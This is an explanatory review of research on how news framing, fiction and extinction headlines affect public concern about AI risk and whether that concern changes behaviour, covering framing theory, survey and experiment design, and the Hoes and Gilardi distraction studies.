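# How media framing affects public concern about advanced AI risk, and whether concern changes behaviour

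## How studies measure framing, concern and behaviour

Research on media framing and AI risk examines how news reports, films, talks and campaign messages affect what people think about the dangers of advanced AI, and whether those thoughts affect what people do. For example, researchers can test whether an article claiming that AI could end humanity changes how worried readers say they are. They can also test whether readers then use a chatbot less, switch to another company's product, write to a politician, or stop a company from training its models on their conversations. Researchers know a good deal about the effects on reported worry but much less about the effects on behaviour.

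Existential risk here means the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Immediate harms are those that AI already causes or could soon cause, such as bias, misinformation and job loss. Some critics suspect that talk of extinction lowers concern about immediate harms, a claim called the distraction hypothesis.

By February 2026, about half of US adults said they used chatbots, and about a quarter said they did so daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Using a chatbot teaches people something about the product, such as that it can draft a decent email and sometimes invents facts. It teaches them very little about loss of control over AI, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. Almost nobody has experienced this, so people depend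 on others' accounts of the risk, some of them fictional. When asked which technology first came to mind at the mention of AI, about three in ten respondents named chatbots, while about one in ten named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*.

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues argued in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) that people learn about a risk from others and from the media when they have no direct experience of it. They added that direct experience can reassure people, as driving tends to do with cars, or alarm them, as a flood does. Daily use of a chatbot could plausibly have either effect on concern about AI.

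### Framing, agenda-setting and social amplification

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) in a way that promotes a particular account of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it and what to do about it. For example, an editor can present the same week's AI news as a story of progress or as a story of danger. Framing also involves leaving things out. A reporter who describes AI purely as a race between the United States and China leaves little room for the idea that both might stop.

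Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% chose the certain option. Kahneman and Tversky also described the same options by the number of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would certainly die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. With this wording, only 22% chose the certain option.

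Experiments with AI articles rarely separate the effect of emphasis from the effect of information. An article about extinction and one about medical progress present different facts and cite different experts, so a reader who becomes more worried may have responded to new information as well as to the emphasis. It is safer to treat most "framing effects" on AI concern as a mixture of the two. Entman also warned that a frame in a text does not necessarily influence readers, because they bring their own ideas to it.

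Agenda-setting concerns which subjects people regard as important, whatever their opinions on them. In the classic test, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked each voter to name the key issues and measured how prominently nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasters covered each issue. The correlation between the emphasis in major news items and the emphasis among voters was +.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw said this did not prove that the media had influenced voters, because they had compared voters as a group with the media as a group, and editors might have been following their readers. They thought this unlikely in Chapel Hill, since five of the nine outlets were national and none of the other four came from the town. If agenda-setting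 applies to AI, a long run of extinction stories could lead people to name AI as a major problem even if no single story changes their estimate of the danger.

Kasperson and colleagues asked why some hazards that experts rate as minor provoke strong public reactions. They proposed that information about a risk passes through "stations", such as scientists, public agencies, the news media, activist groups and friends, and that each station strengthens some signals and weakens others. In their account, the most important features of the information are its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and which symbols it calls up. Their leading case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They judged that the radioactivity it released would probably kill nobody, yet the accident led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and greater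 opposition to nuclear power. The same process can also reduce public concern, and they gave indoor radon and smoking as examples of serious, well-documented hazards that attracted little public interest.

Two points in their account apply to AI. They expected open disagreement among experts to increase public doubt about whether anybody understands a hazard, and experts disagree openly about extinction from AI. They also refused to equate amplified concern with exaggerated concern, because in their view no "true" risk exists apart from society's interpretation of it. Their caution is useful here even to someone who rejects that general view, because there is no agreed probability of an AI catastrophe by which to judge the public's worry too high or too low. Its makers described the framework as fledgling, and it doesn't estimate how strong any of these influences is.

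### Concern, likelihood, impact and policy support

Concern is how worried a person says they are about a risk. Researchers ask separately how likely the harm is, how large its impact would be, whether AI is capable of causing it, and what governments or companies should do. Reports of survey results often do not distinguish between these measures.

People can rate a risk as unlikely but very damaging. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 US registered voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 harms. Both groups rated existential risks as less likely but more damaging than economic or ethical ones. These ratings don't show whether a person is calm because the event seems remote or very worried because it would be so terrible. A message about extinction also has more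 room to change likelihood ratings than impact ratings, because most readers already think extinction would be bad.

Likelihood ratings also depend on which outcomes people are asked to rate. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) gave each participant a random 15 of 71 short scenarios, which ranged from "AI promotes innovation" to "AI considers humans as a threat". The 119 academic experts rated the scenarios as more likely and less risky than the 1,110 members of the public did. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study, voters gave higher likelihood ratings than experts. The lists of scenarios probably explain much of the difference. Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed only harms, while Brauner and colleagues included many developments that people might welcome, so a high likelihood rating in their study did not necessarily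 mean that someone expected harm.

Answers also depend on the conditions stated in a question. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked an audience at Harvard for the probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. A respondent who expects governments to intervene may answer 50% but hold a much lower overall estimate.

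Support for a policy differs from belief that a risk is likely. Before the Harvard event, 93% of respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but only 57% put the probability at 40% or more. People can consistently hold both views, just as they insure their houses against fires they do not expect. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore asked about policy separately, with one question on the pace of AI development and another on who should manage the risks. More than half of both voters and experts preferred to manage the risks through international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs, though voters wanted slower development than experts did.

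### The steps from exposure to habit

Seeing an article about the end of humanity is exposure. If the reader then tells a researcher that AI worries her more than before, her attitude has changed, or at least her answer has. If she says she will give up her chatbot, she has stated an intention. Deleting the app is a single act. If she still works without the chatbot three months later, it is reasonable to call that a lasting habit.

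Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the next, because people drop out at each step for different reasons. Nearly everyone in an experiment reads the text because the researcher gives it to them, but many would scroll past it at home. A change in attitude may also be short-lived. Few people have a settled opinion about AI catastrophe, so when a pollster asks, they form an answer from whatever comes to mind, which is likely to include a warning they read five minutes earlier. The wording of the question can also affect their answers. Entman recounts that a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the survey question stressed civil liberties, and supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

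Intentions are easy to state, and research on other kinds of behaviour has found that people often fail to carry them out. Kasperson and colleagues likewise listed forming an intention and taking action as separate steps. Deleting an app takes seconds, and so does reinstalling it. Changing a habit is harder because it usually requires another way of doing the same work.

Observed behaviour is what someone records people doing, such as deleting an app or changing a setting. Self-reports in surveys are weaker evidence, because people may misremember what they did or describe themselves too favourably. The attitude–behaviour gap is the difference between what people's stated attitudes would lead one to expect and what they do. A gap need not mean that people are insincere, because they may have no useful way to act on their concern. Safety tools are features or products that people can use to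 reduce AI-related harms, such as training opt-outs, parental controls and detectors of AI-made content. None of them protects its user from extinction, so a reader who is badly frightened of that may find nothing to do about it. Behaviour is also not proof of concern, since many people cancel subscriptions because of the price.

### What each study design can show

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to messages by chance. This tends to spread age, politics and earlier worries evenly across the groups, so researchers can attribute a difference between the groups to the message. In a pre-post design, they question the same people before and after a message. Without a control group, they cannot separate the message's effect from that of other events in between.

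An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose 400 people rate their concern about AI on a scale from 0 to 10, read a warning, and rate it again. Their mean rises from 5.0 to 6.0, and it is tempting to conclude that the warning raised concern by 1.0 point. But suppose the researchers had also assigned 400 others, by chance, to an article about gardening, and the mean in that group rose from 5.0 to 5.4. Perhaps an alarming AI story broke that day, or perhaps the first question set people thinking. Whatever the cause, the readers of the warning would presumably have moved by 0.4 anyway, so the effect of the warning is:

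(6.0 − 5.0) − (5.4 − 5.0) = 0.6 points

The simple before-and-after comparison overstated it by two-thirds.

Even the 0.6 may be too high because of a demand effect, in which participants change their answers because they guess what the researcher hopes to find. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, since people who have just read a warning about AI can guess easily, while people who have read about gardening cannot. Researchers can disguise the purpose of the study, ask again some weeks later, or record an action. An experiment can measure behaviour if it gives participants a chance to act. If the invented study had offered all 800 people a link to a training opt-out and 4% of each group had used it, the warning would have raised concern by 0.6 points with no visible effect on that behaviour.

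The Harvard survey was given before and after an hour-long event, with no control group. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about the dangers of advanced AI, and Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Because the event lasted only about an hour, outside news is unlikely to explain the rise. Social pressure is a likelier explanation, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, so their views after the event are unknown.

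Polls that track opinion over the years are mostly repeated cross-sections: researchers put the same questions to different people each time. They show how a population's answers move, but they cannot show who changed. In Gottfried and colleagues' figures, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI went from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026, which looks like a small drift. Over the same period the share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose by 20 points among Democrats. The modest overall rise hid two larger movements that partly offset each other, and inside each party there may be further movements that no percentage reveals. (Pew recruits its respondents from a standing panel, so some people may answer in more than one year, but these published shares do not follow individuals.)

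Measuring a trend also requires asking the same question each time. According to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026), the share of US adults who said they had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026. Pew changed the question's wording before the 2026 survey, so some of the last 10-point rise may come from the new wording. If concern rises between two polls, a film released between them is only one of the events that could explain the rise.

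App-market data come from firms that estimate how many people download, open or delete an app. The data measure behaviour, often daily, and avoid demand effects because users aren't asked any questions. But they are weak evidence of motives, since a price rise, an outage or a rival's new release can produce the same dip as a protest. Someone who deletes the app may also keep using the service in a web browser.

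Sales figures for other products have the same strengths and limits. Kasperson and colleagues describe how Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, after which worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, fell by more than 25%. The hazard was immediate, buyers could avoid it by choosing another cheese, and there was little doubt about why consumption fell. When an AI company loses users in the week of an alarming headline, a researcher needs more evidence before attributing the loss to the headline, such as user figures for a comparable app that the headline was not about, or interviews with the people who left.

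## Articles that praise AI or warn of it: the general framing experiments

Experiments on news about AI often compare two frames. A "social progress" frame presents AI as a way to solve problems and improve lives. A "Pandora's box" frame presents it as something that may escape control and end in disaster. Journalists used both frames for nuclear energy and nanotechnology long before applying them to AI.

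The experiments in this section mostly measure support for AI or trust in it, not concern, and none recorded what people did afterwards. The University of Delaware's *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence* found that in March 2020 most Americans supported developing AI and few wanted to ban it, but a majority also favoured regulating it. A message that lowers support therefore does not necessarily raise concern.

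### One sentence of praise or warning

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment within that survey. The polling organisation NORC questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,936 US adults. All read a short definition of AI as the ability of computers to make decisions and think in ways similar to humans. One group read nothing else. A second group also read that "some say" AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A third also read that "some say" it brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A fourth read both statements, in random order.

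The researchers also randomly assigned each person to one of four picture conditions: an Amazon Echo speaker and the Siri logo, two friendly-looking personal robots, the killer machines from the *Terminator* films and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, or no picture. Combining the four texts with the four picture conditions made 16 groups of roughly 120 people each.

Participants then said how strongly they supported or opposed developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI altogether. Bingaman and colleagues reversed the scores on the ban question and averaged the three answers into a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant neither support nor opposition. Average support was 2.59 after the sentence of praise, 2.55 after both sentences, 2.50 after neither and 2.41 after the warning.

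The only statistically significant difference in support for AI was between people who read the praise and people who read the warning. Bingaman and colleagues estimated it at 0.17 standard deviations, which is small. A randomly chosen reader of the praise would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the warning about 55% of the time, against 50% if the sentences had no effect. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had read only the definition, so the experiment cannot show whether the praise raised support or the warning lowered it. Even people who had read that AI could end humanity leaned slightly in favour of AI. The warning combined everyday disruption with extinction, which later experiments with extinction headlines separated.

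The pictures had no detectable effect by themselves, but they did in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read the praise and saw the Echo and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among people who read the warning and saw the film machines. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that the pictures alone did not lead people to a conclusion about AI, and that a sentence with a matching message supplied one. This is plausible, since a smart speaker might remind one person of a kitchen timer and another of a microphone in the living room, and many people enjoy *The Terminator* without treating it as a forecast.

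The gap of 0.48 points between those two groups probably overstates the effect, because it compares the highest of 16 averages with the lowest. With groups of this size, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the extremes. Pure chance is a less likely explanation here because the interaction between text and pictures was statistically significant (p = .01) and the extreme groups were the ones in which text and picture most obviously agreed. I still expect a repeat of the study to find a smaller gap.

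The experiment measured support immediately after a single sentence, so it does not show how long the difference lasted or what months of similar headlines might do.

### A whole article with almost no effect

Obozintsev (2018), in *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, found little sign that a full article influences readers more than a single sentence does. She took a *New York Times* article about software that recognises people's emotions from their faces and bodily responses, and edited it into four versions. One described benefits, such as better medical treatment. Another warned that insurers might raise the fees of customers who seemed depressed and that employers might reprimand staff who looked bored. A third contained both sets of passages, and a fourth contained neither. In March 2018, 176 students completed the study for course credit.

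The students rated their hope, enthusiasm, worry and fear, and answered questions about AI's safety, its effect on society and the threat it might pose to human existence. Which version they read made no significant difference to worry, fear, perceived safety or general opinions of AI. The one significant result was that students felt most hopeful and enthusiastic after the article that contained both benefits and dangers. Obozintsev suggests that admitting the dangers made the praise more believable. But she ran more than thirty statistical tests, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two would come out significant by chance. The national experiment does not support her explanation either, since people who read both sentences were no more favourable than people who read only the praise.

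Small samples could explain most of the null results. With about 44 students per version, a study has only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between praise and warning in the national survey. The mixed article made an effect even harder to detect. Obozintsev compared everyone who had read about the dangers with everyone who had not, but half of the first group had also read about the benefits, which may have cancelled some of the effect.

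The article was also a poor match for some of the questions, since a story about bored employees gives readers little reason to change their views on human extinction. Many students also seemed to have a frightening version of AI in mind already. When Obozintsev asked what they thought of when they heard about AI, most answers expressed fear of a threat to humanity, whichever version of the article they had read, and several students named *The Terminator*. She did not check whether students had read the article.

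### Experiments after the arrival of chatbots

Both Delaware experiments took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when few people had had a conversation with an AI system. Broad opinion may have changed less since then than one might expect. SCIMEP (2026), a research group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and found that they saw both risks and benefits in AI, much as it had reported in 2022. But readers who use a chatbot at work can now check an article against their own experience.

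Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, ran two experiments in Germany in August 2025. In the first, 862 adults read a short news article about a study in which a chatbot gave better answers to patients' questions than doctors did. One version stressed the benefits, and the other stressed uncertainty, harm and the problem of who is accountable. The researchers also varied whether the article described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neutral terms.

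When the article described the chatbot neutrally, readers of the progress version trusted AI more than readers of the risk version, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. When it described the chatbot as warm or precise, the difference was about zero, based on adding up the published coefficients. Silva Luna and colleagues think these descriptions reassured readers of the risk version but added nothing for readers who had already been told about the benefits. If so, a few reassuring words about a product can offset a warning in the same article. The progress version also raised people's stated intention to use such systems by 0.34 points, but this result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Every article had a frame, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of praise from the effect of warning.

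In the second experiment, 868 other people read a progress or risk version of an article about AI and labour shortages, then used a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces. Which version they read made no reliable difference to how far they trusted the chatbot (a difference of 0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.32), how useful they found it or whether they intended to use such systems. The risk version made people more afraid, and more fearful people trusted the chatbot less, but this indirect effect was only about 0.05 points. The researchers randomly assigned the articles but not the fear, so something else about fearful people may explain even this small effect.

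The design doesn't establish that a few minutes with a working chatbot outweighs a frightening article, though that would fit Kasperson and colleagues' point that direct experience can reassure. The article concerned the labour market and the chatbot explained a medical technology, so the warning had little to do with what people were judging. The researchers also excluded 180 people who had sent the chatbot no message or had given identical answers across several blocks of questions, and those who sent no message may have included some of the wariest people.

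In both experiments, people's existing attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and use of it mattered more than the article they read. Silva Luna and colleagues combined these three measures into one index. In the first experiment, people one point higher on the index scored about one point higher on intention to use AI, roughly three times the effect of the progress version. Part of this association is circular, since people who already like AI will naturally say they intend to use it.

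Warnings may also change how people weigh the risks and benefits they see. For *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) gave each of 1,150 people in Germany one of six invented newspaper articles about factory robots that work beside humans. Each article covered safety, job security or workers' autonomy and presented the robots either favourably or unfavourably. The frame changed people's ratings of the robots' risks, benefits and overall value.

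Brauner and colleagues then calculated how strongly the risk and benefit ratings predicted overall value under each frame. After a favourable article, higher benefit ratings predicted higher value and higher risk ratings predicted lower value, independently of each other. After an unfavourable article, benefit ratings predicted value less strongly among people who saw high risks. For example, a worker might expect a robot to spare her back but also think it could injure her. After reading a warning, she may value that benefit less, even if she still expects it. The calculation rests on correlations between answers from the same survey, and nobody has shown the same pattern for extinction risk. The German articles were about chatbots, jobs and factories. Readers in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) received stronger material, including a "Doomsday" packet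 of articles about severe, large-scale harms.

### Technology news, science fiction and conversation

Outside experiments, people choose what they read and watch. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) studies this with a follow-up to the national survey of March 2020. In that survey, NORC asked 1,936 people how often they followed technology news, watched science fiction and talked about new technology with people they knew. It interviewed 1,205 of them again that September and October.

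It had also asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Nearly half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers". About 13% gave a Pandora's box answer, 11% mentioned science fiction and 9% gave a social progress answer. Only 56 people, or 3% of the sample, mentioned an AI takeover or the end of the world. By contrast, among 114 news stories from major US newspapers and broadcasters between March and October 2020, 55% used a progress frame and 33% a Pandora's box frame. People who watched more science fiction were no more likely to give a Pandora's box answer, possibly because even people who avoid the genre know its most famous examples.

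People who followed technology news in March became more favourable to AI by the autumn, compared with people who did not. The difference between people who followed it almost daily and those who hardly ever did was 0.30 points on the same 0-to-4 scale. Brewer and colleagues interpret this as an effect of mostly positive coverage.

The same association could arise because people who like technology choose to read about it. In a survey by SCIMEP (2022), support for AI was higher among people who paid more attention to science and technology news, but also among people with more education and higher incomes. Education, income, or a general enthusiasm for gadgets, which the survey did not measure, could each produce the association with news.

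Brewer and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by accounting for education, income, politics and reliance on technology, and by comparing people whose support for AI had been the same in March. But three survey questions measure support imperfectly. Suppose two people both scored 2.5 in March, but one reads technology news every day. She is probably somewhat keener on AI than her score indicates. Her score in September will therefore tend to be higher than the other person's, even if the news had no effect on her. The study also lost 38% of its participants between the two interviews, which adds to the doubt. For these reasons, the small differences from the randomised experiments are better evidence of cause than the larger one from the panel, even though the panel studied what people really read and watched.

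Neither science fiction viewing nor conversation predicted a change in support on its own, but the combinations did. Among regular followers of technology news, the statistical model predicted autumn support of 2.89 for regular science fiction viewers and 2.30 for people who did not watch it. Among people who never followed such news, the figures were 2.40 and 2.33. Brewer and colleagues suggest that favourable news made the helpful machines in fiction seem realistic and the murderous ones far-fetched.

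Talking about technology showed the opposite pattern. Among science fiction fans, predicted support was 2.65 for people who never talked about technology and 1.77 for people who regularly did. Perhaps friends talk more about menacing films than benign ones, but the survey did not ask what people discussed. These predictions are for people at the extremes of two habits at once, and there cannot have been many of them. With all three combinations added, the model explained 49.3% of the variation in autumn support, up from 48.5%.

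More recent data, from a national panel of US adults between 2023 and 2025, suggest that media habits are a fairly weak guide to opinions of AI. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists*, media exposure predicted the panel's views of climate science, and of science in general, much better than their views of AI. One possible reason is that news outlets disagree less about AI than about the climate. In her thesis, Obozintsev also analysed 64 stories from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *USA Today* and CNN, and found no significant differences in how often each outlet used each frame. Her sample was small, ended before chatbots became common and contained nothing from Fox News or MSNBC, where she thought coverage was more likely to follow political lines.

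## Extinction headlines and everyday harms: three experiments with 10,800 people

The one-sentence warning in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment combined disrupted lives with the end of humanity. Critics who accept the distraction hypothesis think that the more people hear about extinction, the less they worry about everyday harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this on 10,800 people in 2024 and found no consistent sign of it. Their published results cover attitudes, but not the part of the critics' argument about governments and funders.

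### Why extinction talk might distract

The worry is older than ChatGPT. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk. The worry became a public dispute in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

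Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave perhaps the best argument for the hypothesis in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argued that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many dangers, and money spent on one problem is unavailable for another. People also have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so public discussion tends to focus on one subject. If that subject is rogue superintelligence, less attention remains for surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers.

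Richards and his co-authors add that rules written for one danger may be bad for another. Limits on the open release of AI models make sense if the aim is to stop a system from escaping human control, but they could obstruct efforts to make AI companies more transparent or to prevent monopolies.

Other critics stress who benefits from warnings of extinction. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender name wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat, and they associate talk of the end of the world with AI firms. A *Nature* editorial of June 2023 argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine helps those firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

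Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke this argument into premises and found some of the causal links unsupported. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development then made people worry about extinction. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future harms. Both sides of this dispute have a stake in it. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google.

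Calling something a distraction also assumes that attention belongs elsewhere, which the philosopher Huw Price disputes. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which could also wipe people out but gets little money because it is so improbable. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He wants the same community to work on both kinds of risk.

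Experiments with headlines can test the psychological part of the hypothesis, which is whether reading about extinction makes people take everyday harms less seriously. They cannot show how likely extinction is or how a government should divide its budget.

### Five headlines and a questionnaire

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part more than once. They used Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. The samples were balanced by gender and ideology but were not random samples of either country.

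In each study, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines about existential risks, each with a short lead text. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results.

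Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each one, on a scale from 1 to 5. They call this measure capability, although the wording also prompts people to judge likelihood. They came to suspect that it mixed several judgements, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be, both on scales from 1 to 10. In June they measured all three, using both the old scale and a 1-to-10 scale for capability.

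None of these questions measures concern itself. Hoes and Gilardi write that people are "more concerned" about immediate harms, but they base this on ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

### What the extinction headlines changed

The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. The fourth column divides each effect by the length of its scale, which is 4 points for a 1-to-5 scale and 9 points for a 1-to-10 scale. A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect.

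| What people rated | Study and scale | Effect in points | Share of the scale's range | P value | P value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | +7.0% | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | +6.3% | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | +3.4% | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | +4.5% | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
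| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | +3.0% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | +1.6% | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | +4.0% | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | +0.8% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | −4.7% | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | +1.2% | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause it. The February rise of 0.28 points is 7% of the scale's range. The average would rise by that much if 28 of every 100 readers moved up one point and the rest did not move. The result appeared again in June on the same scale, but on the 1-to-10 scale it was weaker and no longer significant after correction.

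Most ratings of immediate harms rose slightly after people read extinction headlines; they should have fallen if the headlines distracted people from those harms. In February, belief that AI could cause immediate harm went up by 0.18 points, almost two-thirds as much as belief that it could cause existential harm. Perhaps a frightening headline about one danger makes AI seem worse in general. But the control group had read nothing, so some of the rise may have come from reading any five news items about AI. A control group that read neutral news about AI might solve this problem.

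In June, all four groups, including the people who had just read five headlines about extinction, rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. This is unsurprising, since AI systems already produce misinformation and have not caused an existential catastrophe.

The impact ratings are harder to interpret. People rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally, whereas the voters in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey thought existential risks would do more damage. The rating scale may partly explain the difference, because it stops at 10 and someone who gives mass job losses a 9 can rate human extinction only one point higher.

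These ratings therefore do not establish which danger worries people more. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a press release about the study, announced that people fear for their jobs more than for their survival. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, objected that the data show only that people consider existential risks less likely. The objection seems right. A person may expect to lose her job to AI and still find the small chance of extinction more frightening. (How well each subject works in a campaign is another matter, which *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested directly.)

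### The one result that looks like distraction

In May, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did, a difference of nearly 5% of the scale's range. This may be because a biased hiring program seems minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The same readers rated immediate harms as slightly more likely, so they might have thought that such harms would happen but matter less.

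Before correction, this result was clearly significant. Afterwards its P value was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, meaning that they wrote them down before collecting the data. If none of the 69 effects existed and they tested each at the 5% level, they could still expect three or four significant results:

69 × 0.05 = 3.45

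If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 97%. Researchers correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test, but they then miss more real effects.

The correction usually makes it harder for researchers to reach their main conclusion, but here it made it easier, because the conclusion is that an effect is missing. There is also no real difference between P values of 0.051 and 0.049. A reader who cares only about the distraction hypothesis could reasonably give weight to the uncorrected result.

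The June study is better evidence against the May result than the correction is. Participants were asked about impact again, and the study found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. The published estimate and P value imply a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from −0.18 to +0.40. A true fall of 0.42 is well outside that range.

The June study did not find distraction, but its interval extends to a fall of 0.18, or 2% of the scale. A large loss of perceived impact is therefore unlikely, but the study does not rule out a small one. To argue that distraction is negligible, researchers would have to say in advance how small an effect they would ignore, and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

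It isn't clear why the two studies disagreed. Half of the May participants were British, while all the June participants were American. In May, each person rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, and in June each person rated all of them. A simple average of the two effects is about −0.16 points, which is in the direction of distraction but not clearly different from zero with samples of this size. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that they found no consistent evidence of distraction is fair, but they overstate it in their article's title, where they write that existential risk narratives do not distract. Hoes was more careful in the press release, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

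### Attention outside a survey

The questionnaire may have hidden some distraction from immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi asked everyone about those harms, which reminded people of them just after the extinction headlines might have pushed them out of mind. Newspaper readers get no such reminder. If an editor gives the front page to a warning about superintelligence, a story about a faulty benefits algorithm may move to page 12, where many readers will never see it, though they might still call such algorithms a serious problem if a pollster asked.

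McCombs and Shaw avoided this difficulty in Chapel Hill by asking voters to name the key issues themselves. Hoes and Gilardi had two measures that come closer to capturing competition for attention. They asked participants to rank risks by impact, which forces people to put one risk below another, and they asked about the importance of other societal issues. Their article does not report how the headlines affected either measure.

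Participants read the headlines once and answered straight away, so the rise in belief that AI could cause existential harm may have faded within days. Months of coverage could also affect readers differently from five headlines, either by building up fear or by making them tired of the subject. The studies took place within five months in 2024, so they don't capture reactions to the AI incidents and warnings of 2026.

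ChatGPT rewrote the headlines, which made the groups easier to compare but the reading less realistic. People normally know which outlet they are reading and often trust or dismiss a story because of it. A tabloid's doomsday headline, with a picture of a robot, might have a different effect from the same claim in the sober style of *The New York Times*. But few people would read five extinction headlines in a row, so the exposure was unusually strong.

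### The argument after publication

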